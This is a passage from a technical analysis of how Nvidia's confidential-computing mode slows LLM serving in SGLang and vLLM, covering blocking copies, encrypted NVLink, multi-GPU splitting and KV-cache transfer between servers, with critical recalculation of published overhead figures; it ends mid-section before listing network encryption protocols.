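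With overlap scheduling, the CPU prepares the next decode step while the GPU works on the current one. Nemotron can't use it in SGLang because some of its layers keep a running summary of the text, and each update depends on the previous step. The CPU and GPU therefore take turns even without confidential mode, so turning it on causes no loss of overlap. Confidential mode added 0.33 milliseconds to each Nemotron step at a concurrency of 16 and 0.36 milliseconds at 64. Because the steps themselves grew from 12 to 22 milliseconds, the loss shrank from 2.8% to 1.7%.

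Asad and Grunseid attribute this remainder to a single encryption set-up of about 11 microseconds per step, but the delay they measured is about 30 times as long. At 12 microseconds per launch, that delay would equal about 30 launches that their CUDA graphs did not capture.

### How the overlap disappears

Qwen3-8B ran with overlap scheduling on. Without protection, the CPU queues step N+1 while the GPU is still working on step N. It doesn't need to see the new tokens first, because they will already be in the GPU's memory, where step N+1 reads them. With protection, the blocking copy of each step's tokens, described earlier, changes the order:

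1. The GPU starts step N.
2. The CPU requests the copy, and the call blocks. It returns only after the GPU has finished the step and the driver has decrypted the tokens.
3. The CPU prepares step N+1 while the GPU waits.
4. The CPU launches step N+1, and the GPU resumes work.

This explains most of the rise from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds per output token reported earlier for a concurrency of 64. GPU utilization, the share of time the GPU is busy, fell from 74% to 57%, which implies the GPU was idle for about 1.4 milliseconds per token interval without confidential mode and 3.6 with it. Time to first token rose from 259 to 409 milliseconds. Prefill is mainly arithmetic, which confidential mode barely slows, so new prompts probably spent most of the extra 150 milliseconds waiting for the scheduler.

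Larger batches did not help, because the time added to each step grew with the number of requests. Dividing the concurrency by the throughput gives about 2.2 milliseconds of added time per step for 16 requests, 2.4 for 32 and 3.7 for 64, although these figures include the wait for first tokens. The most likely reason for the growth is that the CPU has more to prepare when more requests are in progress, and overlap no longer hides that work.

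With protection on, the GPU was idle more of the time, and its power draw fell from 687 watts to 543. Output fell further than power did, so the GPU used about 29% more energy per token, although Asad and Grunseid conclude that protection does not increase energy use.

### What the patches change

The main patch moves the copy to a separate worker thread. The call still blocks the worker, but the main thread can go on to prepare the next step. Verma and Drean report that Nvidia's own serving program, TensorRT-LLM, uses the same arrangement.

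NVIDIA lists two further changes. SGLang can now replay CUDA graphs during prefill as well as decode, which reduces the number of launches. FlashInfer, a library of GPU functions that times several versions of a function and picks the fastest, now uses a different clock. Confidential mode restricts the usual GPU timers because precise timing can leak information. Asad and Grunseid found that these timers could return negative durations, so FlashInfer had been choosing versions based on meaningless measurements.

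Asad and Grunseid describe their results as two ends of a range on "the same workload", but the table above covers three models of very different sizes. They did not publish an unpatched result for the 72-billion-parameter model, whose longer steps would have hidden some of the delay even without the patch. The single-GPU test of Qwen3-8B is better evidence that the worker thread helps. The thread cut time per output token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, close to the 5.48 measured without protection. The loss of under 1% also applies to only one combination of prompt and answer length. Across ten combinations, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%, for prompts of 4,096 tokens and answers of 1,024.

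Verma and Drean found that confidential mode added about 1% to the interval between tokens in the best case with adapted software, and about 30% with unmodified vLLM under heavy load. Asad and Grunseid report that the standard releases of the serving programs did not yet include the worker thread in mid-2026. A developer with its own serving software would have to make the equivalent change itself.

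### Losses by workload on the B300

Yin and Wang ran unmodified vLLM on a single B300 with several models.

| Workload | Without protection | With protection | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, 1.19 requests sent per second | 1,193 tokens/s | 1,180 tokens/s | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, dense | 3,302 tokens/s | 2,873 tokens/s | 13.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B, dense | 2,357 tokens/s | 2,022 tokens/s | 14.2% |
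| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, mixture of experts | 5,282 tokens/s | 3,981 tokens/s | 24.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, mixture of experts | 5,583 tokens/s | 4,040 tokens/s | 27.6% |

The 1.1% for GPT-OSS-120B comes from the lightly loaded test mentioned earlier. At about 1,000 tokens per answer, users requested roughly 1,190 tokens per second, and both servers delivered almost exactly that, so the test could not reveal a loss of capacity. The fixed-rate tests on the H100 did measure capacity, because they sent more requests than the server could handle.

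Mixture-of-experts models lose about twice as large a share of their speed as dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Yin and Wang attribute this to more frequent small exchanges between the CPU and the GPU, but their figures for the Gemma models suggest a simpler cause. Protection added 70 microseconds per token to the dense model and 68 to the mixture-of-experts model. If both tests used the same concurrency, the added time was nearly equal, and the percentage loss doubled only because the mixture-of-experts model was more than twice as fast. For the Qwen models, the added time was 45 microseconds for the dense model and 62 for the mixture-of-experts model, so extra exchanges may explain part of that difference.

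Longer requests reduce the percentage loss. Verma and Drean ran Gemma-4-31B in vLLM on a B300 with eight concurrent requests. The loss was 22% with 128-token prompts and answers, and 11% with 8,192-token prompts and 512-token answers.

### Why vLLM's asynchronous scheduling becomes harmful

vLLM calls its form of overlap asynchronous scheduling and switches it on by default. Yin and Wang compared it with synchronous scheduling, in which the CPU collects the results of one step before it prepares the next. They used Qwen3.6-27B with 128 concurrent requests.

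| Scheduling | Protection | Throughput | Time per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous | off | 4,522 tokens/s | 23.64 ms |
| Synchronous | off | 4,153 tokens/s | 26.56 ms |
| Asynchronous | on | 3,550 tokens/s | 31.10 ms |
| Synchronous | on | 4,104 tokens/s | 26.92 ms |

Asynchronous scheduling shortens each step by 2.9 milliseconds on an unprotected GPU but lengthens it by 4.2 milliseconds on a protected one. Losing the overlap explains why the saving disappears, but not why the step gets slower than with synchronous scheduling. The extra delay probably comes from the queueing of copies described earlier, because vLLM sends small pieces of data for the next step while the previous step's results are still being copied back. With synchronous scheduling, the CPU makes one copy of about 512 bytes at the end of a step, when nothing else is using the path. Yin and Wang attribute the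 delay to setting up separate streams and arbitrating between the transfers, but a patch that removed the extra streams saved only 0.7 milliseconds.

Turning off asynchronous scheduling, which takes one command-line option, recovered 554 of the 972 tokens per second lost to protection, or 57%. The protected server was still 9.2% slower than an unprotected one with asynchronous scheduling on, so a developer would need about 10% more GPUs. Yin and Wang conclude that the slowdown "essentially vanishes", but they compare the two servers with asynchronous scheduling off, and those results differ by about 1%. That is the wrong comparison for a developer choosing whether to protect a fleet, because without protection it would leave asynchronous scheduling on.

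The difference matters more for the mixture-of-experts Qwen model. Turning off asynchronous scheduling raised its protected throughput from 3,981 to 4,296 tokens per second. Yin and Wang put the remaining loss at about 5%, but it is 19% when compared with the unprotected default of 5,282 tokens per second.

The benefit of the option also varied between sessions. In a later series with the dense Qwen model, it recovered only 22% of the gap at a concurrency of 128, the same level as before, and nothing at 512. In the earlier H200 figures, asynchronous scheduling neither helped nor hurt in confidential mode. These are all single runs, so it is safer to conclude that the default, asynchronous scheduling, stops helping than that it always does harm.

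### The claim of 92% recovery

Synchronous scheduling eliminates the overlap. To restore it, Yin and Wang wrote a patch of about 30 lines that moves vLLM's blocking copy to a worker thread, as in SGLang. vLLM is written largely in Python, which normally lets only one thread run Python code at a time. The worker thread gives up its turn while it waits inside Nvidia's driver, so the main thread can continue.

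| Concurrency | Protected, default | Protected, worker thread | Unprotected, default | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,629 tokens/s | 3,942 tokens/s | 4,653 tokens/s | 31% |
| 512 | 5,026 tokens/s | 5,518 tokens/s | 6,020 tokens/s | 49% |

At a concurrency of 512, the patch recovered 492 of the 994 tokens per second lost to protection, or about half. Yin and Wang write that it closes "up to 92%" of the gap, but 92% is what the patched throughput of 5,518 tokens per second comes to as a share of the unprotected 6,020. The patch reduced the loss from 16.5% to 8.3% at this concurrency, and from 22.0% to 15.3% at a concurrency of 128.

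The B300 result is provisional because the researchers lost access to the hardware before they could repeat the test. A version of the patch for the H200 raised protected throughput by 6 to 7%, which supports the mechanism but not the exact size of the B300 gain.

The patch recovers much less than the SGLang patches did. One plausible reason is that it moves only the copy of results from the GPU, so the main thread still waits for about six small copies to the GPU at every step. If so, vLLM could recover more with further work. Verma and Drean report that their own early changes cut the overhead for a Gemma model by 40% in some experiments.

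### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small, fast model, or an extra part of the main model, propose several tokens ahead. The main model then checks all of them in one step, keeps those that match what it would have produced, and discards the rest. When most of the proposed tokens are right, one step of the main model yields several tokens. The technique is most useful at low concurrency, when the GPU has arithmetic capacity to spare.

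It also adds exchanges between the CPU and the GPU. Verma and Drean found that it raised the overhead of confidential mode on a single Blackwell GPU from between 21 and 26% to about 70%. They don't specify whether this means added time or lost throughput, and the two differ greatly:

- If 70% is added time per token, the throughput loss is 1 − 1/1.70, or 41%.
- If 70% is lost throughput, each token takes 3.3 times as long.

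Added time is the more likely meaning. Most of the paper's decode figures use it, and the paper describes the worst overall increase in the interval between tokens as "over 100%", whereas a factor of 3.3 would be an increase of 233%. If so, the range without speculation corresponds to a throughput loss of 17 to 21%.

Speculation can still be worthwhile under protection, but only if it would make the unprotected model at least about 1.37 times as fast. Below that, it slows the protected model down. For example, if speculation cuts the unprotected model's time per token from 10 to 5 milliseconds, it cuts the protected model's from about 12.4 to 8.5, a speedup of about 1.5 times instead of 2.

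Yin and Wang saw a similar effect with GLM-4.7-Flash, a model with built-in speculation. Protection slowed it by a factor of 1.30 to 2.42, a loss of 23 to 59%, depending on concurrency. The loss was largest with one request at a time and heavy speculation. Neither team tested speculation with the patched software, so nobody has shown how much of this loss the worker thread would remove.

### Why faster GPUs lose a larger share

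If a step takes a time T without protection and protection adds a time t, the throughput loss is

L = t / (T + t)

A faster GPU shortens the step time T, but the added time t does not shrink at the same rate because it depends mainly on the CPU, the driver and the protected path between CPU and GPU. If t is 1 millisecond, a step that would otherwise take 9 milliseconds loses 10% of its throughput. On a GPU three times as fast, the same step would otherwise take 3 milliseconds, and the loss is 25%.

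Yin and Wang observed almost this change, with the same workload losing about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300. But the B300 required a newer version of vLLM, which may account for some of the difference. Blackwell also has a larger t than Hopper for kernel launches. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode makes them take about 3.5 times as long on Blackwell and about twice as long on Hopper.

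Zhu and colleagues measured larger losses on the H200 than on the H100. The H200 has faster memory, but without protection the 8-billion-parameter model ran at about 132 tokens per second on both GPUs. The losses differed because protection added 0.73 milliseconds per token on the H200 and 0.55 on the H100.

Anything else that shortens a step, such as compressed weights, better kernels or models that use fewer parameters per token, has the same effect as a faster GPU. Even the small loss that remained in Asad and Grunseid's Nemotron measurements would grow as a percentage of throughput. An added 0.36 milliseconds reduces throughput by 1.7% when a step takes 22 milliseconds. It would reduce throughput by almost 5% if hardware three times as fast cut the step to about 7 milliseconds and the CPU's work took as long as before.

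## The cost of splitting a model across GPUs with encrypted links

Many large models do not fit on one GPU. Qwen3.5-397B, an open model with 397 billion parameters, needs about 397 GB at 8 bits per weight, while Yin and Wang found 267 GiB (about 287 GB) of memory on each B300 GPU in their server. Using several GPUs can also make a model faster, because eight GPUs that each hold an eighth of every layer can fetch the weights for a decode step in parallel. NVIDIA's *3x Faster AllReduce with NVSwitch and TensorRT-LLM MultiShot* describes using multiple GPUs as essential for low latency, regardless of how much memory each one has.

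When a model is split across GPUs, the GPUs have to exchange intermediate results over NVLink, often many times per token. Confidential mode slows these exchanges, adding to the delays from slow launches and blocking copies that occur even on a single GPU.

### What the GPUs send one another

| Method | What each GPU holds | What crosses NVLink |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results for every token, which an all-reduce adds up twice per layer |
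| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Each token's intermediate result, on its way to the GPUs with the right experts and back |
| Data parallelism | A complete copy of the model or of some layers | Nothing for those layers, since each GPU handles its own requests |
| Pipeline parallelism | A block of consecutive layers | Each token's intermediate result, once per block |

Developers combine these methods. A common arrangement for mixture-of-experts models uses data parallelism for the attention layers and expert parallelism for the experts.

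Tensor parallelism is the most demanding because no GPU can continue until an all-reduce has given it the sum of every GPU's partial results. A hypothetical model with 60 layers that represents each token by 8,192 two-byte numbers (16 KB) needs 120 all-reduces per pass, two per layer. Each all-reduce covers about 0.5 MB in a decode step for 32 requests, and 134 MB when the model reads a prompt of 8,192 tokens. Decode is therefore sensitive to a fixed delay per exchange, and prefill to a loss of bandwidth.

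### Private links on Hopper, encrypted links on Blackwell

Hopper's mode for several GPUs, Protected PCIe, gives one confidential VM exclusive use of all eight GPUs in the server and the four NVSwitch chips that connect them, as Nertney and Mandakolathur describe. The mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but not traffic over NVLink. NVIDIA announced that it had removed NVLink encryption from this mode to improve performance. Attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs.

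This leaves the links open to an attacker who can physically tap them. During inference the links mostly carry intermediate results, so the attacker would see users' data before any weights. An attacker who recorded enough of a layer's inputs and outputs might be able to reconstruct its weights, but the performance studies don't examine this.

Blackwell encrypts NVLink, and a confidential VM no longer has to take the whole server. Yin and Wang's B300 server could be divided into groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs, and they ran two confidential VMs side by side, each with two GPUs. Support for multi-GPU confidential VMs on Blackwell is recent, and in release notes from August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) still limited each VM to one GPU.

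The switches now belong to the host, whose Fabric Manager program sets their routes. Yin and Wang point out that attestation does not yet let the confidential VM check this program or the routes. Encryption should keep a misrouted message unreadable, so Blackwell relies on it instead of the private, verified switches that Hopper uses.

### The loss of multicast

In a simple all-reduce, the GPUs form a ring and pass partial sums to their neighbours. With N GPUs this takes 2N − 2 steps, or 14 steps for eight GPUs. With multicast, a GPU sends data once and the switch delivers it to all the others. The switch can also add numbers as they pass through. According to NVIDIA, an all-reduce then takes two steps regardless of the number of GPUs.

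Blackwell's switches are outside the protected area and handle encrypted data, which they cannot add, so confidential mode disables multicast. Verma and Drean report that NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs, instead uses rings or trees of direct links. This has little effect on expert parallelism because it sends different data to different GPUs.

Some serving software, such as SGLang, has its own all-reduce. SGLang's function for combining the all-reduce with the normalization step after it originally needed multicast memory. Nvidia's patch gives the function ordinary shared GPU memory instead, so it can still run. Asad and Grunseid found that SGLang's all-reduce otherwise worked unchanged in confidential mode.

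Verma and Drean say Blackwell slows down more than Hopper, whose switches are inside the protected area, partly because Blackwell loses multicast. But Hopper probably could not add numbers in the switch under Protected PCIe either, at least with the driver covered by NVIDIA's 2025 release notes. Those notes list the driver's multicast functions, which NCCL needs for this, as unsupported in that mode. Verma and Drean used a later driver and did not publish a separate test of multicast.

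### How much slower the links become

Asad and Grunseid measured NVLink between four B200s. The changes below follow from their speeds.

| Test | Without protection | With protection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read by copy engines | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12.0% |
| Write by copy engines | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | −10.9% |
| Read by the GPU's processors | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | −18.1% |
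| Write by the GPU's processors | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | −18.3% |
| All-reduce in NCCL | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −15.7% |
| All-to-all in NCCL (every GPU sends different data to every other) | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −12.8% |
| Delay of a short write | 3.7 microseconds | 14.5 microseconds | 3.9 times as long |

The figures in the first four rows are too high for a single GPU's links, so they are probably totals over the twelve sender-receiver pairs, which would mean about 760 GB/s per pair without protection.

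Asad and Grunseid put the loss for both NCCL operations at 10%, but the speeds they report give 16% for the all-reduce and 13% for the all-to-all. The cause of the loss is harder to determine. The unprotected all-reduce, at 185 GB/s, is so much slower than a direct copy that the figure may be an average over small and large messages. If so, the 16% would include fixed delays as well as lost bandwidth. If the unprotected run used multicast, the 16% would also include the loss of that feature.

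Yin and Wang copied data between two B300s at 510 GB/s inside a confidential VM, more than 40 times as fast as their protected copies between CPU and GPU. They had no unprotected run for comparison, so this result doesn't show how much protection slowed the link. When they disabled NVLink, NCCL fell back to a network connection that carried only about 10 MB/s.

Encryption does not seem to be the main cause of the delay. Asad and Grunseid found that short writes took 10.8 microseconds longer with protection. Verma and Drean found that protection added 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper, even though Hopper does not encrypt NVLink. They suspect the delay comes from bookkeeping by the GPU's secure firmware, which is closed source.

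For large transfers, Blackwell kept 89% of its bandwidth and Hopper 94%. If the two generations are otherwise alike, encryption accounts for about half of Blackwell's 11% loss. This is broadly consistent with a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, which states that Blackwell's links have hardware that encrypts at or near full speed.

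The two effects can be combined:

added time per exchange = fixed delay + V × (1/b₁ − 1/b₀)

Here V is the amount of data, b₁ the bandwidth with protection and b₀ the bandwidth without it. For the hypothetical model, with the NCCL all-reduce speeds and a fixed delay of 10 to 15 microseconds:

- In a decode step for 32 requests, the lower bandwidth adds only 0.5 microseconds per all-reduce. The fixed delays bring the total to between 1.3 and 1.9 milliseconds per step.
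- For a prompt of 8,192 tokens, the lower bandwidth adds 135 microseconds per all-reduce, and the total is about 18 milliseconds.

Training also depends on these exchanges, and its throughput fell by 10 to 19% in Asad and Grunseid's tests and by 18 to 32% in Verma and Drean's.

### MiniMax-M2.7 with patched software

Asad and Grunseid's main test used MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active for each token. They compressed its weights to 4 bits and ran it in patched SGLang with tensor parallelism across eight B200s. With 32 concurrent requests, 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers, the loss was 3.6% in one session and 2.8% in the other. On four GPUs, it was 1.5%. Each result compares medians of five runs.

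With only one request in progress, protection caused no measurable slowdown. The protected server produced 177 tokens per second and the unprotected one 173, a difference within the noise of a single run. A decode step took about 5.8 milliseconds, so a fixed delay of 10 microseconds on each of 60 all-reduces would have reduced throughput by 9%. Most of that delay must have been absent. The delay may arise when the system dispatches each operation separately, in which case replaying a whole decode step as a CUDA graph would avoid it.

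The loss was much larger for short answers. Server time per completed request is the answer length divided by throughput, and the last column below shows how much this time increased with protection. For 256-token answers, it rose from 150 to 176 milliseconds.

| Answer length | Without protection | With protection | Throughput loss | Added server time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 1,701 tokens/s | 1,456 tokens/s | 14.4% | 25 ms |
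| 512 tokens | 2,301 tokens/s | 2,068 tokens/s | 10.1% | 25 ms |
| 1,024 tokens | 2,551 tokens/s | 2,372 tokens/s | 7.0% | 30 ms |
| 2,048 tokens, single run | 2,531 tokens/s | 2,504 tokens/s | 1.1% | 9 ms |
| 2,048 tokens, first session of five runs | 2,586 tokens/s | 2,493 tokens/s | 3.6% | 30 ms |
| 2,048 tokens, second session of five runs | 2,582 tokens/s | 2,510 tokens/s | 2.8% | 23 ms |

Protection added roughly 25 milliseconds to each request, regardless of answer length. The one exception, a run with a 1.1% loss, is probably due to noise, so about 3% is a better estimate for 2,048-token answers.

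The same 25 milliseconds explains why the loss grew with concurrency. At 64 concurrent requests, the unprotected server spent 491 milliseconds per request, so an extra 25 milliseconds would mean a loss of 4.8%. Asad and Grunseid measured 5.4%. At 128 requests, the predicted loss is 6.9% and the measured loss was again 5.4%. Both differences are small enough to be noise.

### Whether encrypted links cause this loss

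Asad and Grunseid attribute the loss to the encrypted all-reduces during prefill and regard it as a hardware limit that software can't remove. Their results do not fit this explanation well. By the formula above, a 1,024-token prompt would add only 3 to 4 milliseconds in the hypothetical model. The added time should also grow in proportion to prompt length, because more data crosses the links. But with 4,096-token prompts and 1,024-token answers, protection added about 17 milliseconds per request, no more than with shorter prompts.

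They also report that GPU utilization was higher with protection on, and take this as a sign that the GPUs were encrypting traffic. But utilization also counts time an all-reduce spends waiting for another GPU to catch up.

A delay that is the same for every prompt could come from the CPU's work at the start of each request. In Asad and Grunseid's timings, each kernel launch takes roughly 27 microseconds longer with eight protected GPUs than with one unprotected GPU, so about 900 launches would add 25 milliseconds. Prefill could plausibly need that many, but there is no launch count to confirm it. If launches are the cause, better software could reduce the loss further.

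### Splitting the attention layers

Encrypting traffic between GPUs does seem to slow requests noticeably when prompts are long and tensor parallelism splits the attention layers. Asad and Grunseid ran two models with expert parallelism, 32 concurrent requests and 256-token answers. MiniMax-M2.7 ran on four GPUs, with its attention layers split across pairs. Qwen3.5-397B ran on eight, each with a complete copy of the attention layers. The added times below are server time per request, calculated as before.

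| Prompt length | MiniMax, attention split | Qwen, attention not split |
|---|---|---|
| 4k tokens | 9.0% loss, 23 ms added | 11.1% loss, 37 ms added |
| 8k tokens | 12.6% loss, 41 ms added | 8.3% loss, 34 ms added |
| 16k tokens | 11.4% loss, 47 ms added | 2.2% loss, 15 ms added |
| 32k tokens | 14.5% loss, 96 ms added | 1.8% loss, 25 ms added |

For MiniMax, the added time rose by about 2.6 milliseconds for every additional 1,000 prompt tokens. The formula gives about 2.0 milliseconds for the hypothetical model, so slower links are a plausible cause. For Qwen, the added time did not grow with the prompt, and its share of the total time shrank as the rest of the work increased.

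The two tests differed in the model, the precision of the weights and the number of GPUs as well as in the form of parallelism, although Asad and Grunseid write that only the form of parallelism differed. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

One of their other results is hard to reconcile with a delay of 2.6 milliseconds per 1,000 tokens. MiniMax with full tensor parallelism on eight GPUs showed no measurable loss for 32k-token prompts and 2,048-token answers at a concurrency of 16, although that delay should have caused a loss of nearly 5%. Overlap scheduling, which was on in that test and off in the other two, may have hidden some of the delay.

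### Nvidia's claim of 98%

NVIDIA advertises that protected inference runs at 98% of unprotected performance. It bases this figure on tests of Qwen3.5-397B in patched SGLang on a B300 server, with all answers 1,024 tokens long. The table shows the throughput losses.

| Concurrency | 1,024-token prompts | 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
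| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Only two of the 14 results show a loss of 2% or less. The average loss is 3.9%, so "96%" would describe the tests better. NVIDIA does not state how many GPUs it used or how it divided the model among them, but the weights alone require at least two GPUs.

The choice of baseline may also understate the loss. NVIDIA notes that the baseline ran without SGLang's symmetric memory option, which lets NCCL arrange its buffers so that GPUs can access one another's data directly. This allows faster all-reduces. Some of these all-reduces depend on multicast, which confidential mode blocks, so a protected server could probably use the option only in part, if at all.

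SGLang leaves symmetric memory off by default, so the comparison is fair for a developer that uses the default settings. A developer that has tuned its unprotected servers could lose more than NVIDIA measured. NVIDIA does not report how much faster the baseline would have been with symmetric memory on.

### Why Kimi K2.6 slows down much more

Verma and Drean measured far larger losses with Kimi K2.6, a large open model from Moonshot AI. They ran it in unmodified vLLM with tensor parallelism across eight B300s.

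| Load | Added time per output token | Loss of decode throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 1 request, short prompt | 118% | 48% |
| 4 requests, short prompts | 99% | 48% |
| 16 requests, long prompts | 69% | 37% |
| 32 requests, long prompts | 49% | 30% |

A separate comparison used 128 requests, enough to saturate the server, so larger batches no longer helped. The loss was 32%, and a developer would need about 47% more GPUs to make up for it.

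Most of the difference from MiniMax and Qwen probably comes from the software. Blocking copies and slow launches delay unmodified vLLM at every step, and launches take even longer with several GPUs. Any exchange between GPUs outside its CUDA graphs may also add the fixed delay of 10 to 15 microseconds. Verma and Drean report that TensorRT-LLM, which Nvidia has adapted to confidential mode, can reduce the added time to about 1% even for larger models.

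The results differ most clearly in the single-request tests. Both tests used tensor parallelism across eight Blackwell GPUs. Protection more than doubled the time per token for Kimi in unmodified vLLM but had no measurable effect on MiniMax in patched SGLang. The models and GPU versions also differed, so the software may not explain the whole gap, but the MiniMax result shows that encrypted links do not have to slow decode much.

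### Choosing how widely to split

A narrower split reduces the loss. With Kimi in vLLM, Verma and Drean compared tensor parallelism across four and eight GPUs:

| Load | Loss on four GPUs | Loss on eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 request | 41% | 54% |
| 4 requests | 36% | 57% |
| 128 requests | 27% | 32% |

Splitting MiniMax across four GPUs instead of eight affects total output more than it affects the slowdown from protection. With 64 concurrent requests, one protected copy on eight GPUs produced 3,943 tokens per second. Two protected copies on four GPUs each, with 32 requests per copy, would produce 2 × 2,420 = 4,840 tokens per second, or 23% more, if they did not slow each other down. This would also exceed the 4,170 tokens per second from one unprotected copy on eight GPUs.

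Despite this gain, protection reduces output by 1.5%, because the same split would produce 4,916 tokens per second without protection. But a developer that has split its model across too many GPUs could recover far more output by correcting the split than it would lose to protection.

Two copies of the model also leave less memory for the KV cache than one, and splitting one copy across more GPUs may still be worthwhile when a single request has to finish quickly. With Kimi in unmodified vLLM, protection reduced the speed of a single request to 59% of its unprotected speed on four GPUs and 46% on eight. Eight GPUs would therefore have to be at least 1.28 times as fast as four without protection to remain faster with protection. If a model needs the memory of all eight GPUs, the developer can't use the four-GPU split.

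## Networks between servers, rack-scale systems and other accelerators

When a model doesn't fit on the eight GPUs of one server, or its developer spreads the work over several servers for speed, data also has to cross a network. Normally the network card reads and writes GPU memory directly. Confidential mode on Blackwell servers blocks this, so the data has to go through the CPUs at both ends.

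### Why one copy may need several servers

Eight B200s have 8 × 183 = 1,464 GB of memory. NVIDIA's performance projections for its newest rack include a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters. At 8 bits per weight, that model needs 2,000 GB and doesn't fit. At 4 bits it needs 1,000 GB, which leaves 464 GB for KV caches.

Suppose the KV cache of the hypothetical 60-layer model from the previous section stores a key and a value for each token in every layer, each made up of 8 × 128 two-byte numbers. Each token then takes 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 4,096 bytes per layer, or about 0.25 MB in total, and a request with 32,768 tokens has a cache of 8 GB. NVIDIA's projections go up to 400,000 tokens. A cache of that length would take 98 GB, so the remaining 464 GB would hold only four of them.

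Developers also use several servers because prefill and decode work best with different numbers of GPUs and different batch sizes, which separate machines let them choose for each phase. When both phases share a GPU, a long prompt can occupy it with arithmetic for seconds, and users who are already receiving answers have to wait. If the phases run on separate machines, the prefill machine has to send the KV cache to the decode machine, because decode reads it at every step.

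### The detour through both CPUs

Servers usually send the cache with GPUDirect RDMA. The first server's network card reads the GPU's memory over PCIe and sends the data to the second server's network card, which writes it into the other GPU's memory. The CPUs set up the transfer but do not handle the data.

Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA outright, so the data has to travel from GPU to CPU to CPU to GPU. A post on Nvidia's developer forum, *GPUDirect RDMA in CC mode*, cites the release notes for driver 575 for the same restriction. Combined with the bounce-buffer path described earlier, the route would be:

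1. The first GPU encrypts the cache and writes it to a bounce buffer in main memory.
2. The driver in the first confidential VM decrypts it into private memory.
3. The network card cannot read private memory either. Software in the VM encrypts the cache again and places it in memory shared with the host.
4. The card sends the encrypted data to the second server, whose card writes it into shared memory there.
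5. The second VM decrypts the data into its private memory. Its driver then encrypts it once more for the GPU and places it in another bounce buffer.
6. The second GPU fetches the data and decrypts it.

This makes three encryptions and three decryptions, and the CPUs perform four of these six operations. The two VMs must also check each other's attestation before they exchange keys, because a confidential VM on Blackwell can include at most eight GPUs, all in one server.

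### An estimate for one KV cache

The times below are estimates, because Asad and Grunseid did not measure split prefill and decode under protection. Each is the cache size divided by the transfer speed from one GPU to another. A 400 Gb/s network link carries 50 GB/s, and the encrypted path between CPU and GPU carries about 10 GB/s.

| Route | Speed | 8 GB cache | 98 GB cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, by GPUDirect RDMA | 50 GB/s | 0.16 s | 2.0 s |
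| Detour, all stages working at once | 10 GB/s | 0.8 s | 9.8 s |
| Detour, each stage waiting for the one before | 10, 50 and 10 GB/s | 1.8 s | 22 s |
| Detour at a lower reported speed | 3.5 GB/s | 2.3 s | 28 s |

The last row uses a second figure from Asad and Grunseid. Their bandwidth tests gave about 10 GB/s, but elsewhere they report 3.5 GB/s for copies to the GPU with protection and 51.6 GB/s without it. They do not explain the difference. The 10 GB/s figure is better supported because they give results for a full series of copy sizes.

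If tensor parallelism divides the cache among eight GPUs, each GPU has its own encrypted session and moves only an eighth of the data. The 8 GB would then take about 0.1 seconds by the detour and 0.02 seconds directly, so protection would still make the transfer five times as long. This assumes that the CPUs can keep up with all eight sessions.

A user may not notice the whole delay, because serving software can send each layer's cache while the GPU is still working on later layers. The transfer then adds little time if prefill takes longer than the transfer. The total volume also looks manageable. In Asad and Grunseid's test of MiniMax-M2.7 with 32,768-token prompts and 2,048-token answers, a protected eight-GPU server produced 1,159 tokens per second, or 0.57 requests per second. At 8 GB per request, the whole server would transfer about 4.5 GB/s of cache data. A server that only did decode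 would finish more requests and need more bandwidth, but it has eight GPUs to receive the data.

The larger danger is to requests the decode machine is already serving. The small copies in each decode step cannot overlap with other copies in the same context. One 64 MB block occupies the encrypted path for about 7 milliseconds, longer than many decode steps, and an 8 GB cache consists of 125 such blocks. If the small copies queue behind these blocks, every user on that GPU sees slower output for most of a second. Opening a separate context for incoming caches in advance would probably prevent much of this.

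A developer could also give up splitting across servers. It would then lose any throughput the split gained, in addition to the slowdown measured on a single server. None of the single-server comparisons include this loss. If splitting raises an unprotected fleet's throughput by a factor of g, and protection slows a fleet by a factor of s, then a protected fleet without the split needs g × s times as many GPUs as an unprotected fleet with it. If g were 1.2 and s were 1.03, the developer would need 24% more GPUs instead of 3%.

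Both phases can also run in one server, with four GPUs for prefill and four for decode. The cache then travels over encrypted NVLink. At the 510 GB/s that Yin and Wang measured between two protected B300s, transferring 8 GB would take 16 milliseconds. This setup allows less choice in the ratio of prefill to decode GPUs, and the model has to fit on four GPUs.

### Experts on different servers

The detour would slow expert parallelism across servers more than it slows a KV cache transfer, because the cache crosses the network once per request, while experts on several servers exchange data at every layer of every decode step.

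For a rough estimate, take 60 layers with two exchanges each. A small protected copy takes 30 to 40 microseconds, and each exchange needs one copy out of a GPU and one into another:

120 exchanges × 60 to 80 microseconds = 7.2 to 9.6 milliseconds per step

This leaves out the network itself and any waiting. A step that took 10 milliseconds without protection would take 17 to 20, cutting throughput by 42 to 49%. The CPU would also have to act in the middle of each step, so the step could no longer run as a single CUDA graph. A developer with protected eight-GPU servers therefore has a strong reason to keep the experts of each copy of a model on GPUs joined by NVLink and use the network only for KV caches, but a model too large for one server must have its experts spread across several.

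### Encryption on the network

Network encryption protects data on the cable and, depending on the protocol, in the switches. Three protocols are common in data centres:

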